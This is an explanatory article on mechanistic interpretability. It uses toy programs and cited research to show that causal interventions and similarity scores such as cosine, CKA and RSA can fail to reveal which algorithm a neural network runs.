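# Causal interventions, similarity scores and the algorithm a neural network runs

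## What is the difference between a cause inside a network and the algorithm it runs?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer does to the list it receives. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to get from input to output, and mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common working picture in which training produces weights that implement an algorithm, and different parts of the network carry out different steps of it. In this picture, the researcher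 has to find out which part does what.

Much of the evidence about a network's algorithm comes from two methods. Researchers change a number inside the network and check whether the output changes, or they score how closely something inside the network resembles a concept, another network or a proposed algorithm. Both methods can succeed completely without showing which algorithm the network runs. Three very short programs are enough to show why, once some terms are defined.

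### Activations, directions and interventions

While a network processes one input, each layer produces a list of numbers. An *activation* is that list at one layer and, in a language model, at one position in the text. A list of d numbers is also a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation at layer 20 is the encoded input plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. An *internal value* is any quantity one can read from activations. The simplest is the output of a single unit, or neuron, which is one number in the list.

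Single neurons are often poor units of study because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations chosen to represent a concept. To measure how far an activation points along that direction, they take the *dot product* of the two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 5) is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. The dot product is zero for two vectors at right angles and negative for two that point in opposite directions.

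*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses refusal in chat models as its example. Researchers average the activations at some layer over requests that the model refuses, subtract the average over matched requests that it answers, and call the difference a refusal direction. They then use the dot product of a new activation with this direction to measure how refusal-like the activation is. This dot product is a *similarity score*, a number that a researcher constructs to express how alike two things are.

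In an *intervention*, the researcher sets an internal value in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the network continue from there. *Ablation* removes a value by setting it to zero or to an average. *Activation patching* replaces a value with the one it takes when the network runs on another input. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to an activation, giving h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength.

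Whichever of these the researcher uses, the result is a comparison of two runs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of moving an internal value z from its natural setting z₁ to another setting z₂ as

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input and m is a measure of the output, such as how much higher the right answer scores than a wrong one. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced. If the difference is not zero, the output for x depends on z, so z is a cause of that output in the ordinary experimental sense.

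### What a device computes, and by what steps

The word "algorithm" is harder to define than "cause". The usual starting point is *Vision* (1982), in which the neuroscientist David Marr argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. Marr's example is a cash register, which does addition because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, returning an item cancels its price) define addition. The middle level is how the device does this, which includes both a way of representing numbers and an algorithm that works on that representation. It might use Arabic numerals, for instance, and the school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware.

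The three levels constrain one another only loosely. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child with a pencil may use the same carrying rule as the register's wires and transistors, and two programmers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Most important here, one function usually has several algorithms, even when the representation is fixed. In 1976, for example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo matching, the task of pairing up the images from the two eyes. Evidence from human perception later persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed a second one without changing their theory of what the brain computes.

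Interpretability researchers distinguish tasks from algorithms in much the same way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as one hypothesis about how to solve the task, expressed as a graph of intermediate variables, each computed from earlier ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, leave the notion of an algorithm open-ended, requiring only that one can divide it into variables and work out what follows when one of them is held fixed. For most purposes, an algorithm can be defined as a sequence of steps with intermediate variables that computes a function. An *algorithmic claim* about a network is the claim that it computes its output by the steps of a stated algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction formally defines this relation between network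 and algorithm.

A network's weights specify every multiplication it performs, but *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) does not count them as an algorithm for the network. It requires an algorithm to be much more compact than the program it describes, with a length that shrinks to a vanishing fraction of the program's as programs grow. Writing out the weights again does not meet this condition. A theorem in the same work shows that most programs have no algorithm in this sense. Trained networks are far from a random sample of all possible programs, so the theorem does not show that they lack compact algorithms. It does mean that researchers need to establish that a particular network has one before asking which one it is.

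### Three programs for one task

One example is the task of deciding whether two numbers a and b, each 0, 1 or 2, are the same. There are nine possible pairs. Each of the programs below stores its result in a single bit s, which is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". The last step reads s and prints the answer.

Program 1 codes each number as a *one-hot* vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position indicates the number. 0 becomes (1, 0, 0), 1 becomes (0, 1, 0) and 2 becomes (0, 0, 1). The program takes the dot product of the two codes and stores it as s. For the pair 2 and 2, s = 0×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 1. For 2 and 1, the 1s are in different positions, so every product is 0 and s = 0.

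Program 2 subtracts. It computes a − b, sets s to 1 if the result is zero, and sets s to 0 otherwise.

Program 3 uses a table that its author filled in, with one row for each of the nine pairs. It finds the row for the given pair and copies the bit in that row into s, without comparing the numbers.

| Pair (a, b) | Program 1: the three products | Program 2: a − b | Program 3: row | Bit s in all three | Dot product of the one-hot codes |
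|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher has one of these programs, does not know which, and suspects that it compares one-hot codes. The researcher codes a and b by hand, takes the dot product, and checks this score against s. The two agree on all nine pairs, as the last two columns of the table show. Only Program 1 computes the dot product, but the scores would also agree if the program were Program 2, which contains no vectors, or Program 3, which does no arithmetic on the two numbers.

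The measurement is sound, but the score would match s in any program that gets all nine pairs right and keeps its answer in s, because the score and s are both correct answers to the same question. A colleague who thought the program used subtraction could build a different score, equal to 1 whenever a − b is zero, and it would also match s perfectly in all three programs. These matches therefore can't favour one candidate algorithm over another, and a score that matches s need not be a step of the computation.

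So the researcher intervenes by stopping the run just after the program has stored s, flipping the bit, and letting the last step proceed. On the pair (2, 2) the bit goes from 1 to 0 and the program prints "different". On (2, 1) it goes from 0 to 1 and the program prints "same". Flipping the bit reverses the answer in all 27 cases, which cover nine pairs in each of three programs. Activation patching adds to this very clean causal evidence, since putting the s from a run on (2, 2) into a run on (2, 1) also produces "same".

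The result of the edit is also the same for all three programs, and it must be. Let s = f(a, b), where f stands for whichever steps the program uses, and let answer = g(s) be the last step. When the researcher forces s to some value s*, the answer is g(s*), which doesn't depend on f. An edit downstream of a computation therefore gives no information about how the program did that computation, however often the researcher repeats the experiment. Researchers can tell the programs apart by making edits further upstream or by using numbers outside the range from 0 to 2.

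### Do trained networks differ in this way?

The example would matter less if training always led to the same algorithm for a given task. It does not seem to. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained small networks on almost exactly this task, deciding whether two symbols are the same. In the noise-free version the inputs amount to Program 1's one-hot codes passed through a fixed matrix. Yet the solution that Tong and Pehlevan first built by hand, to check that such a network could do the task at all, is closer to Program 2. With z₁ and z₂ for the two input vectors, and sum(·) for the total of a vector's entries, its four hidden units compute

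|sum(z₁ + z₂)| − ρ |sum(z₁ − z₂)|.

If the inputs are equal, the second term cancels, the result is positive, and the network answers "same". If they differ, a large enough weight ρ usually makes the result negative. The probability is (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94 per cent for ρ = 10.

Tong and Pehlevan argue that networks learn this kind of solution when training substantially changes their internal representations, and that these networks can then handle new symbols after training on only a few. When training barely moves the representations from their random starting point, a network can still learn the task, but it shows much less of the add-and-subtract structure and needs to see far more symbols in training. At worst, the number needed grows with the square of the input's length.

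A real network has also gone from something like a table to a calculation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on most sums it had not seen, so it had in effect memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. On the training sums alone, the network computed the same function before and after this change. A person would be unlikely to guess the later method. Sharkey and colleagues note that it uses a Fourier transform and that researchers understood it only in retrospect.

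The layout of the data can affect which algorithm a network learns. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes a task with four data points. Two coordinates form the XOR problem (answer 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1), and a third gives the label directly. When the gap along the third coordinate is large, small networks use two neurons to read the label from it. The other viable solution gives each data point its own neuron, much like a lookup table with four rows.

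Reading the code of the three programs makes it obvious that they differ, but a network has no code of that kind to read. Earlier work on modular addition had presented two kinds of network as running different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons together across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds run the same algorithm. Specialists with complete access to tiny networks can thus disagree about whether they are looking at one algorithm or two, so the question of which algorithm a network runs may not always have as clear an answer as it has for the same-or-different task.

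### What an intervention adds

In the three programs, the score at least matched a value that the program went on to use, but a score can also match a value that nothing uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that picks "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and an otherwise exact copy with one extra neuron. The extra neuron takes the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but it has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. A score for gender would still match this neuron perfectly. Nobody adds such neurons to real models, but Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information that no later layer uses, some of it left over from earlier processing.

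Interventions can distinguish the bit s from the inert neuron, which looks just as good when judged only by its match. Flipping s reverses the answer, while flipping the neuron on its own has no effect. Interventions are also useful for control. Someone can keep the program from ever printing "same" by holding s at 0, without knowing which of the three programs is running.

Causal effects can fall far short of an explanation, and this is clearest in a device that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 1970s chip that ran the Atari game console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only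 one game. Although these effects were real, it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding bits, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording concluded that the lesions brought them little closer to knowing how the processor works. They allowed that the experiment might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, so the problem lay partly in the tasks they used.

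Marr urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models in the same spirit. It lists activation patching among the tools for studying the bottom level, how the system physically realises its representations and processes, and leaves the algorithmic level to other methods, such as the study of systematic errors. This division may be too strict. Mueller and colleagues treat an algorithm as essentially a complete causal graph of how a model will generalise, so on their view every successful intervention supplies part of the graph. Flipping s supplies the arrow from s to the answer, which the three programs share; they differ only in arrows upstream of it.

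## What does a similarity score measure, and what did its maker put into it?

A similarity score comes out of a formula, and before the formula can produce a number, a researcher has to decide what goes into it. Most of the scores in interpretability belong to two families. One compares an activation with a direction, as in the refusal example, and the other compares the activations of two networks. (Scores that compare a network with a proposed algorithm or circuit, such as interchange intervention accuracy and circuit faithfulness, also require interventions.)

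### Comparing an activation with a direction

The dot product of an activation h and a direction v depends on two lengths and an angle:

h · v = |h| |v| cos θ,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Dividing by both lengths leaves the *cosine similarity*,

cos θ = (h · v) / (|h| |v|),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The two scores can rank activations differently. If v = (1, 0), the activation (4, 3) has a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.8, while (2, 0) has a dot product of only 2 but a cosine of 1. Anyone who reports the cosine has decided that the length of an activation doesn't matter.

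The researcher also has to find the direction. The simplest method, used for the refusal direction, is to take a *difference of means*, which is the mean activation on examples that have the concept minus the mean on examples that lack it. The other common method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from an activation h whether the concept is present. A linear probe computes σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the probe's outputs match the researcher's labels as closely as possible, and w then serves as the direction.

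These methods can disagree even on simple data. Suppose the activations (1, 0) and (5, 4) come from texts with the concept, and (0, 1) and (2, 3) come from texts without it. The two averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0), and the score is twice the first coordinate. This score ranks (2, 3), which lacks the concept, above (1, 0), which has it. A probe trained on the same four examples would find a direction close to (1, −1), which gives 1 for both texts with the concept and −1 for both texts without it. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, yet either could reasonably be called the direction for the concept.

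With either method, the researcher's examples define the concept. If the texts that contain the concept are also longer, the direction may partly track length. An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, since a probe could read gender from Sutter and colleagues' inert neuron. Researchers can also derive directions from the network's derivatives, as with the Jacobian lens.

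### One network, many cosines

Suppose a layer with two units produces the activation (1, 1) for one input and (1, −1) for another. The dot product of the two activations is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the two inputs look unrelated. The next layer multiplies the two units by the weights 6 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 6 + 2 = 8 for the first input and 6 − 2 = 4 for the second.

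Now multiply the first unit's output by 3, and divide the weight that reads it by 3. The activations become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the weights become 2 and 2. The next layer still gets 2×3 + 2×1 = 8 for the first input and 2×3 − 2×1 = 4 for the second, and the network's outputs stay the same for every possible input. But the cosine between the two activations is now

(3×3 − 1×1) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8.

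If the factor is k instead of 3, the cosine is (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1 depending on k. The same rescaling works for the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, because multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

Stretching can also change scores against a direction, depending on how the researcher made the direction. A difference of means stretches along with the activations, so the first coordinate's contribution to the dot product grows ninefold. A probe retrained on the stretched activations would learn a weight one third as large for that coordinate, and its score would stay the same as long as its training doesn't penalise large weights.

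Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this problem arises in a class of recommender systems. These systems learn an *embedding*, a list of numbers, for every user and every item, and use the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's to predict whether the user will want the item. Under one standard way of training them, multiplying a coordinate by any factor for the users and dividing it by the same factor for the items changes neither the predictions nor the training objective, but it does change the cosines between items. In one special case, a choice of such factors makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three reasonable choices of scale gave very different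 similarities between items.

A second training method penalises the size of the two sets of embeddings separately and produces only one set of cosines, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training a system on one quantity and then measuring another. If training holds every embedding at length 1, the free factors disappear and the cosine is well defined. This seems right for such embeddings, but the activations inside a language model don't generally have a fixed length. Training settles on some scale for each coordinate, so a cosine measured in a particular network isn't random, but it reflects that scale as well as anything the network does with the values.

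### Comparing two networks

Two networks often have different numbers of units, and even when the numbers match, unit 7 in one needn't correspond to unit 7 in the other. One therefore can't simply take the dot product of an activation from each. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed for neuroscience in 2008, gets around this by asking whether the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. It has four steps:

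1. Choose M inputs and one layer in each network, and record the activation for every input.
2. Within each network, compute how different the activations are for every pair of inputs, for instance as 1 minus their correlation. This gives an M × M table for each network.
3. Keep the half of each table below the diagonal, since the other half repeats it, and write it out as a list of M(M − 1)/2 numbers.
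4. Correlate the two lists.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, makes explicit that this comparison takes two similarity functions, an inner one for pairs of inputs and an outer one for the two lists. Researchers choose both functions. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a rank correlation for the outer function, and others use ordinary correlation.

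*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), works in nearly the same way. Let X be the table of activations for one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The researcher subtracts the mean from every column and computes K = XXᵀ, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the centred activations for inputs i and j. The second network's activations give a table L in the same way. CKA is then the cosine between K and L, with each table treated as one long list:

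CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) × √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²)).

The result lies between 0 and 1. This is the linear version. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel.

Rotating all of a network's activations, shifting them or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one coordinate changes it. For example, suppose a network has the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs. A copy that triples the first coordinate and divides the next layer's weight on it by three gives the same output as the original for every input. The sum in the numerator is 160 and the denominator is √32 × √1312, or about 205, so the CKA between the two networks is 0.78.

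| Choice | Activation against direction | Network against network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Examples that define the direction; texts to score | One set of inputs for both networks |
| Layer | One layer and, in a language model, one position | One layer from each network |
| Centring | Whether to subtract an average activation | Each unit's mean, in CKA |
| Scaling | Raw lengths or unit lengths | Raw units or units with equal variance |
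| Metric | Dot product, cosine or probe output | Measure for pairs of inputs; measure for the two tables |

Any of these can change the score a great deal. For example, centring changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to −1, because subtracting their average, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The score also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA needed about 10,000 images to become stable, while a version with a kernel that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000 and was more sensitive to which images were used.

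The most consequential choice is probably which differences between two networks the score should ignore. A linear map fitted from one network's activations to the other's would match the stretched copy perfectly, whereas CKA gives it 0.78. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared three kinds of map on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They tried to reconstruct one layer from the other with a rotation, then with a rotation and a uniform change of scale, and finally with any linear map plus a shift. For every pair, the score rose as the map was given more freedom. CKA and RSA both tracked the second version closely, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91 respectively. The similarity of two layers is therefore defined only once someone has chosen which transformations to ignore.

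The scores are still useful. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to show that in a very deep image classifier, more than half of the layers had activations much like those of the last one. They then trained a classifier on each layer and confirmed that the later layers added nothing to accuracy. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, grouped 35 vision models by architecture and training method and checked whether models were more similar within a group than across groups. With RSA, average similarity was higher within groups than across them by 3.95 times the typical spread. With CKA the figure was 3.91, and flexible linear maps did less well. The scores therefore reflect something about a network's architecture and training. Models in the same group might still run different algorithms, which Wu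 and colleagues did not test.

### Where scores and computations come apart

The stretched copy has a fairly low score although it does the same computation as the original. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes how much the hidden activations can vary without changing the output in two-layer networks with no nonlinear units, where the output is W₂W₁x for an input x and weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ alters the hidden activations but leaves the output unchanged. In a task with items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. Two networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions, because their output weights can differ.

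They also found limits to this freedom. If one picks the solution with the smallest weights, the training data fully determine the table of similarities between inputs, and the table reflects the task. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its weights has a similar effect, but requiring it to withstand noise in its inputs or to generalise well does not. Two trained networks with similar representations may therefore have been under similar pressures to keep their weights small or to withstand noise in them. It is debatable whether the elephant network runs a different algorithm, since every network in this family multiplies by one matrix and then by another. One could equally say that they all run the same algorithm in different coordinates.

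The opposite error, a high score for different computations, is harder to dismiss. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input, and the other was highly nonlinear. The networks answered both correctly on new inputs, and the last layer read off both answers in the same way. Yet in the layer before it, the linear answer accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one for only about 5 per cent.

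This imbalance distorts RSA. Networks that could answer both questions looked very similar to networks that could answer only the easy one, and very different from networks that could answer only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard questions looked less like one another than like networks trained only on easier ones. This happens partly because training picks up easy features first, and partly because a nonlinear function such as XOR allows several internal codings that no linear map can turn into one another. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the high scores are partly justified, since both sets of networks do compute the easy answer. But the scores are a poor guide to what else the networks compute.

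The mathematics of CKA makes the effect worse. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, took a set of activations, split it into its principal components (the independent directions of variation, ordered by variance) and replaced one component with noise of the same size. If λᵢ is the variance along component i and the noise replaces component k, the CKA between the original and the damaged version is roughly

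(Σ λᵢ² over all i except k) / (Σ λᵢ² over all i).

CKA squares the variances, so small components barely affect the score. If an easy answer has a variance of 10 and a hard one a variance of 1, replacing the hard one with noise leaves a CKA of about 100/101, or 0.99, even though the hard answer is gone.

Cloos and colleagues also started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains, while checking what a simple classifier could read from the result. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the numbers were optimised to a CKA near 1, the classifier could tell which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from them than from the real recordings. There was no general threshold for a good score. On one dataset, the score at which the artificial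 data carried nearly as much of this information as the real data ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

Other experiments have lowered CKA with little effect on performance. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), the experimenters inserted an extra linear layer into a trained network and trained the layer to lower the CKA between its own input and output while keeping the network accurate. The CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. By comparison, pairs of separately trained networks of one common type averaged 0.92 after a linear layer had aligned them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Max Klabunde and colleagues, describes a more extreme case in which moving the activation for a single input brought the CKA between two otherwise identical representations close to zero. If one point moves far enough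 away, its entry in the table of dot products outweighs all the others.

These cases were engineered, so they don't show how often ordinary research goes wrong. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, examined the standard practice in cognitive science of comparing image models by how well they predict human judgments. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human answers to the question of which of three pictures is the odd one out. For each model, they fitted a linear map of its activations to the human answers, then used the fitted model to generate artificial answers with as much randomness as people show. They then measured how well each of the 20 models, with a newly fitted linear map, predicted each set of artificial answers. Since they knew which model had produced each set, they could check whether that model predicted it best.

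With 100,000 answers for fitting, the true model, meaning the one that had generated the data, came first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million answers, it came first less than 80 per cent of the time (guessing would give 5 per cent). The errors were systematic, and one model repeatedly came first on data that others had generated. Restricting the fitted map made the true model easier to identify but lowered every model's accuracy in predicting people. The test used behaviour rather than brain recordings, so the size of the problem for recordings is unknown. The test was also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas no one thinks any of the 20 is the human visual system.

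A single number also doesn't show which parts of two networks match. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, split each image model's activations into concepts and tried to predict one model's concepts from the other's activations. They then substituted the predicted values into the model whose concepts they were predicting and checked whether its decisions changed, which is a kind of intervention. In one comparison, both models had a concept for a background of sky, but only one clearly had a concept for a bluejay's tail.

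### When similar representations do imply a shared algorithm

The failures so far show that similarity between networks does not always reflect what they compute, but under some conditions it might have to. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave networks few ways to succeed. They prove that if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activations exactly into another's at two successive layers, then each unit that the task uses in the first of those layers has a counterpart in the other network, up to scale. The guaranteed share of matched units is m/d, where m is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which a network can solve the task at that layer and d is the number it has. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks with little spare capacity, and it falls to 10 per cent for a network with ten times as many units as it needs.

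In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an *interpretation*, roughly an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, without first working out what that interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks could implement both.

Their test first makes variants of each model, changing only components that play no part in the behaviour, so the variants should keep the model's algorithm. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, the other model should be closer about half the time. The score, *congruity*, is 1 when the other model is closer half the time and 0 when the model's own variant is always closer.

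To test this on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On a task in which a language model completes a sentence with the right person's name, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models to a degree that no one can yet explain.

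So similarity can distinguish algorithms, at least when one compares whole sets of variants and not just a single pair of networks. The theory behind the test puts both an upper and a lower limit on the distance between two interpretations. The upper limit is

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,

where d is the error left after linear maps have translated each model's activations into the other's. The remaining terms express the conditions:

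- The two models must give nearly the same outputs on the task. Δ is a limit on how far they differ.
- In each model, a linear map must be able to predict the output from every layer's activations, and another must be able to predict those activations from the output. δ₁ and δ₂ limit the errors.
- The distance between two implementations must depend only on certain observable parts of the circuit, and the activations must allow one to reconstruct those parts to within ω.
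- All implementations of the same interpretation must lie close together. κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between any two of them.
- The first model's architecture must be able to implement the second interpretation, with activations that also meet the linear condition.

The lower limit also requires that a small change in the circuit cause at most a proportionate change in the activations. If L is the largest ratio of activation change to circuit change for the first model, the distance between interpretations is at least (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(L + 1). Therefore, d can rule out a shared interpretation only if it exceeds δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

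The requirement that the output predict every layer's activations rules out many ordinary algorithms, including Program 2 from the same-or-different task. One can't recover a − b from the answer "different", because −1 and 2 both lead to it. A language model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, which preserves much more information than one bit, but the bound still weakens as the errors grow. The κ terms depend on how detailed the interpretation is. Every accurate network implements the interpretation "produces the right answer", so κ is at its maximum for that interpretation and the upper limit excludes almost nothing. Even if d is zero, the other terms may still allow two different algorithms.

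When the conditions do hold, we learn that two models share an algorithm, but we still have to find out what that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva suggest studying a small model in place of a large one that matches it, which would save a lot of work. But to make their variants of the language models, they had to know which components belonged to the circuit, and earlier researchers had found this out by intervening.

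## What does changing an internal value establish?

A single intervention shows how the output changes on one prompt. Researchers usually want a more general result, so they repeat the edit over a set of prompts and average. For N prompts x₁ to x_N, the *effect size* is

effect = (1/N) Σ [m(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ | do(z = vᵢ))],

where m and z are again the output measure and the internal value, and vᵢ is the replacement value on prompt i. A positive effect means that the unedited network did better on this measure, so z was helping. The result depends on the replacement values, the prompts and the measure, and a different choice can turn a large effect into almost none.

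### Replacement values, prompts and measures

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes the objection that ablating with zeros or averages can put a network into states that no real input would produce. The choice of replacement matters even for a component near the end of the network. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated an attention head in the last attention layer of a small model. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Setting this head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, even where the head had been adding to that score. This happened because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before scoring words. Deleting one part shrinks the activation, and the rescaling then magnifies the rest.

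Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat every replacement as a dose. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false but otherwise alike. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint c, then setting it to v gives the dose

λ = 2(c − v)/(a′ − a).

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its value on the original statement, −1 if it takes its value on the partner statement, and 0 at the midpoint. If those values are 3 and 1, setting the neuron to zero on the original statement gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. If they are 5 and 4, the same ablation gives −9. A study that reports the average effect of zeroing this neuron therefore averages over edits of very different sizes, which nobody chose.

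The prompts determine which components an experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations from one run to the other can reveal the components that handle the two names, but not those that make the network answer with a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. The phrasing of a prompt can also affect the result. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a patching method called causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 under different phrasings.

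The size of an effect depends on how it is measured. Suppose the right answer has a raw score, or *logit*, 10 higher than its only rival's, and an edit cuts that lead to 8. The effect is 2 in logits, but the probability of the right answer falls by only about 0.0003. Averaging can also hide effects. An edit that adds 2 to the lead on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

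### Necessary or sufficient

Patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results are not symmetric. Both directions need a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was *necessary* to maintain it. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was *sufficient* to restore it.

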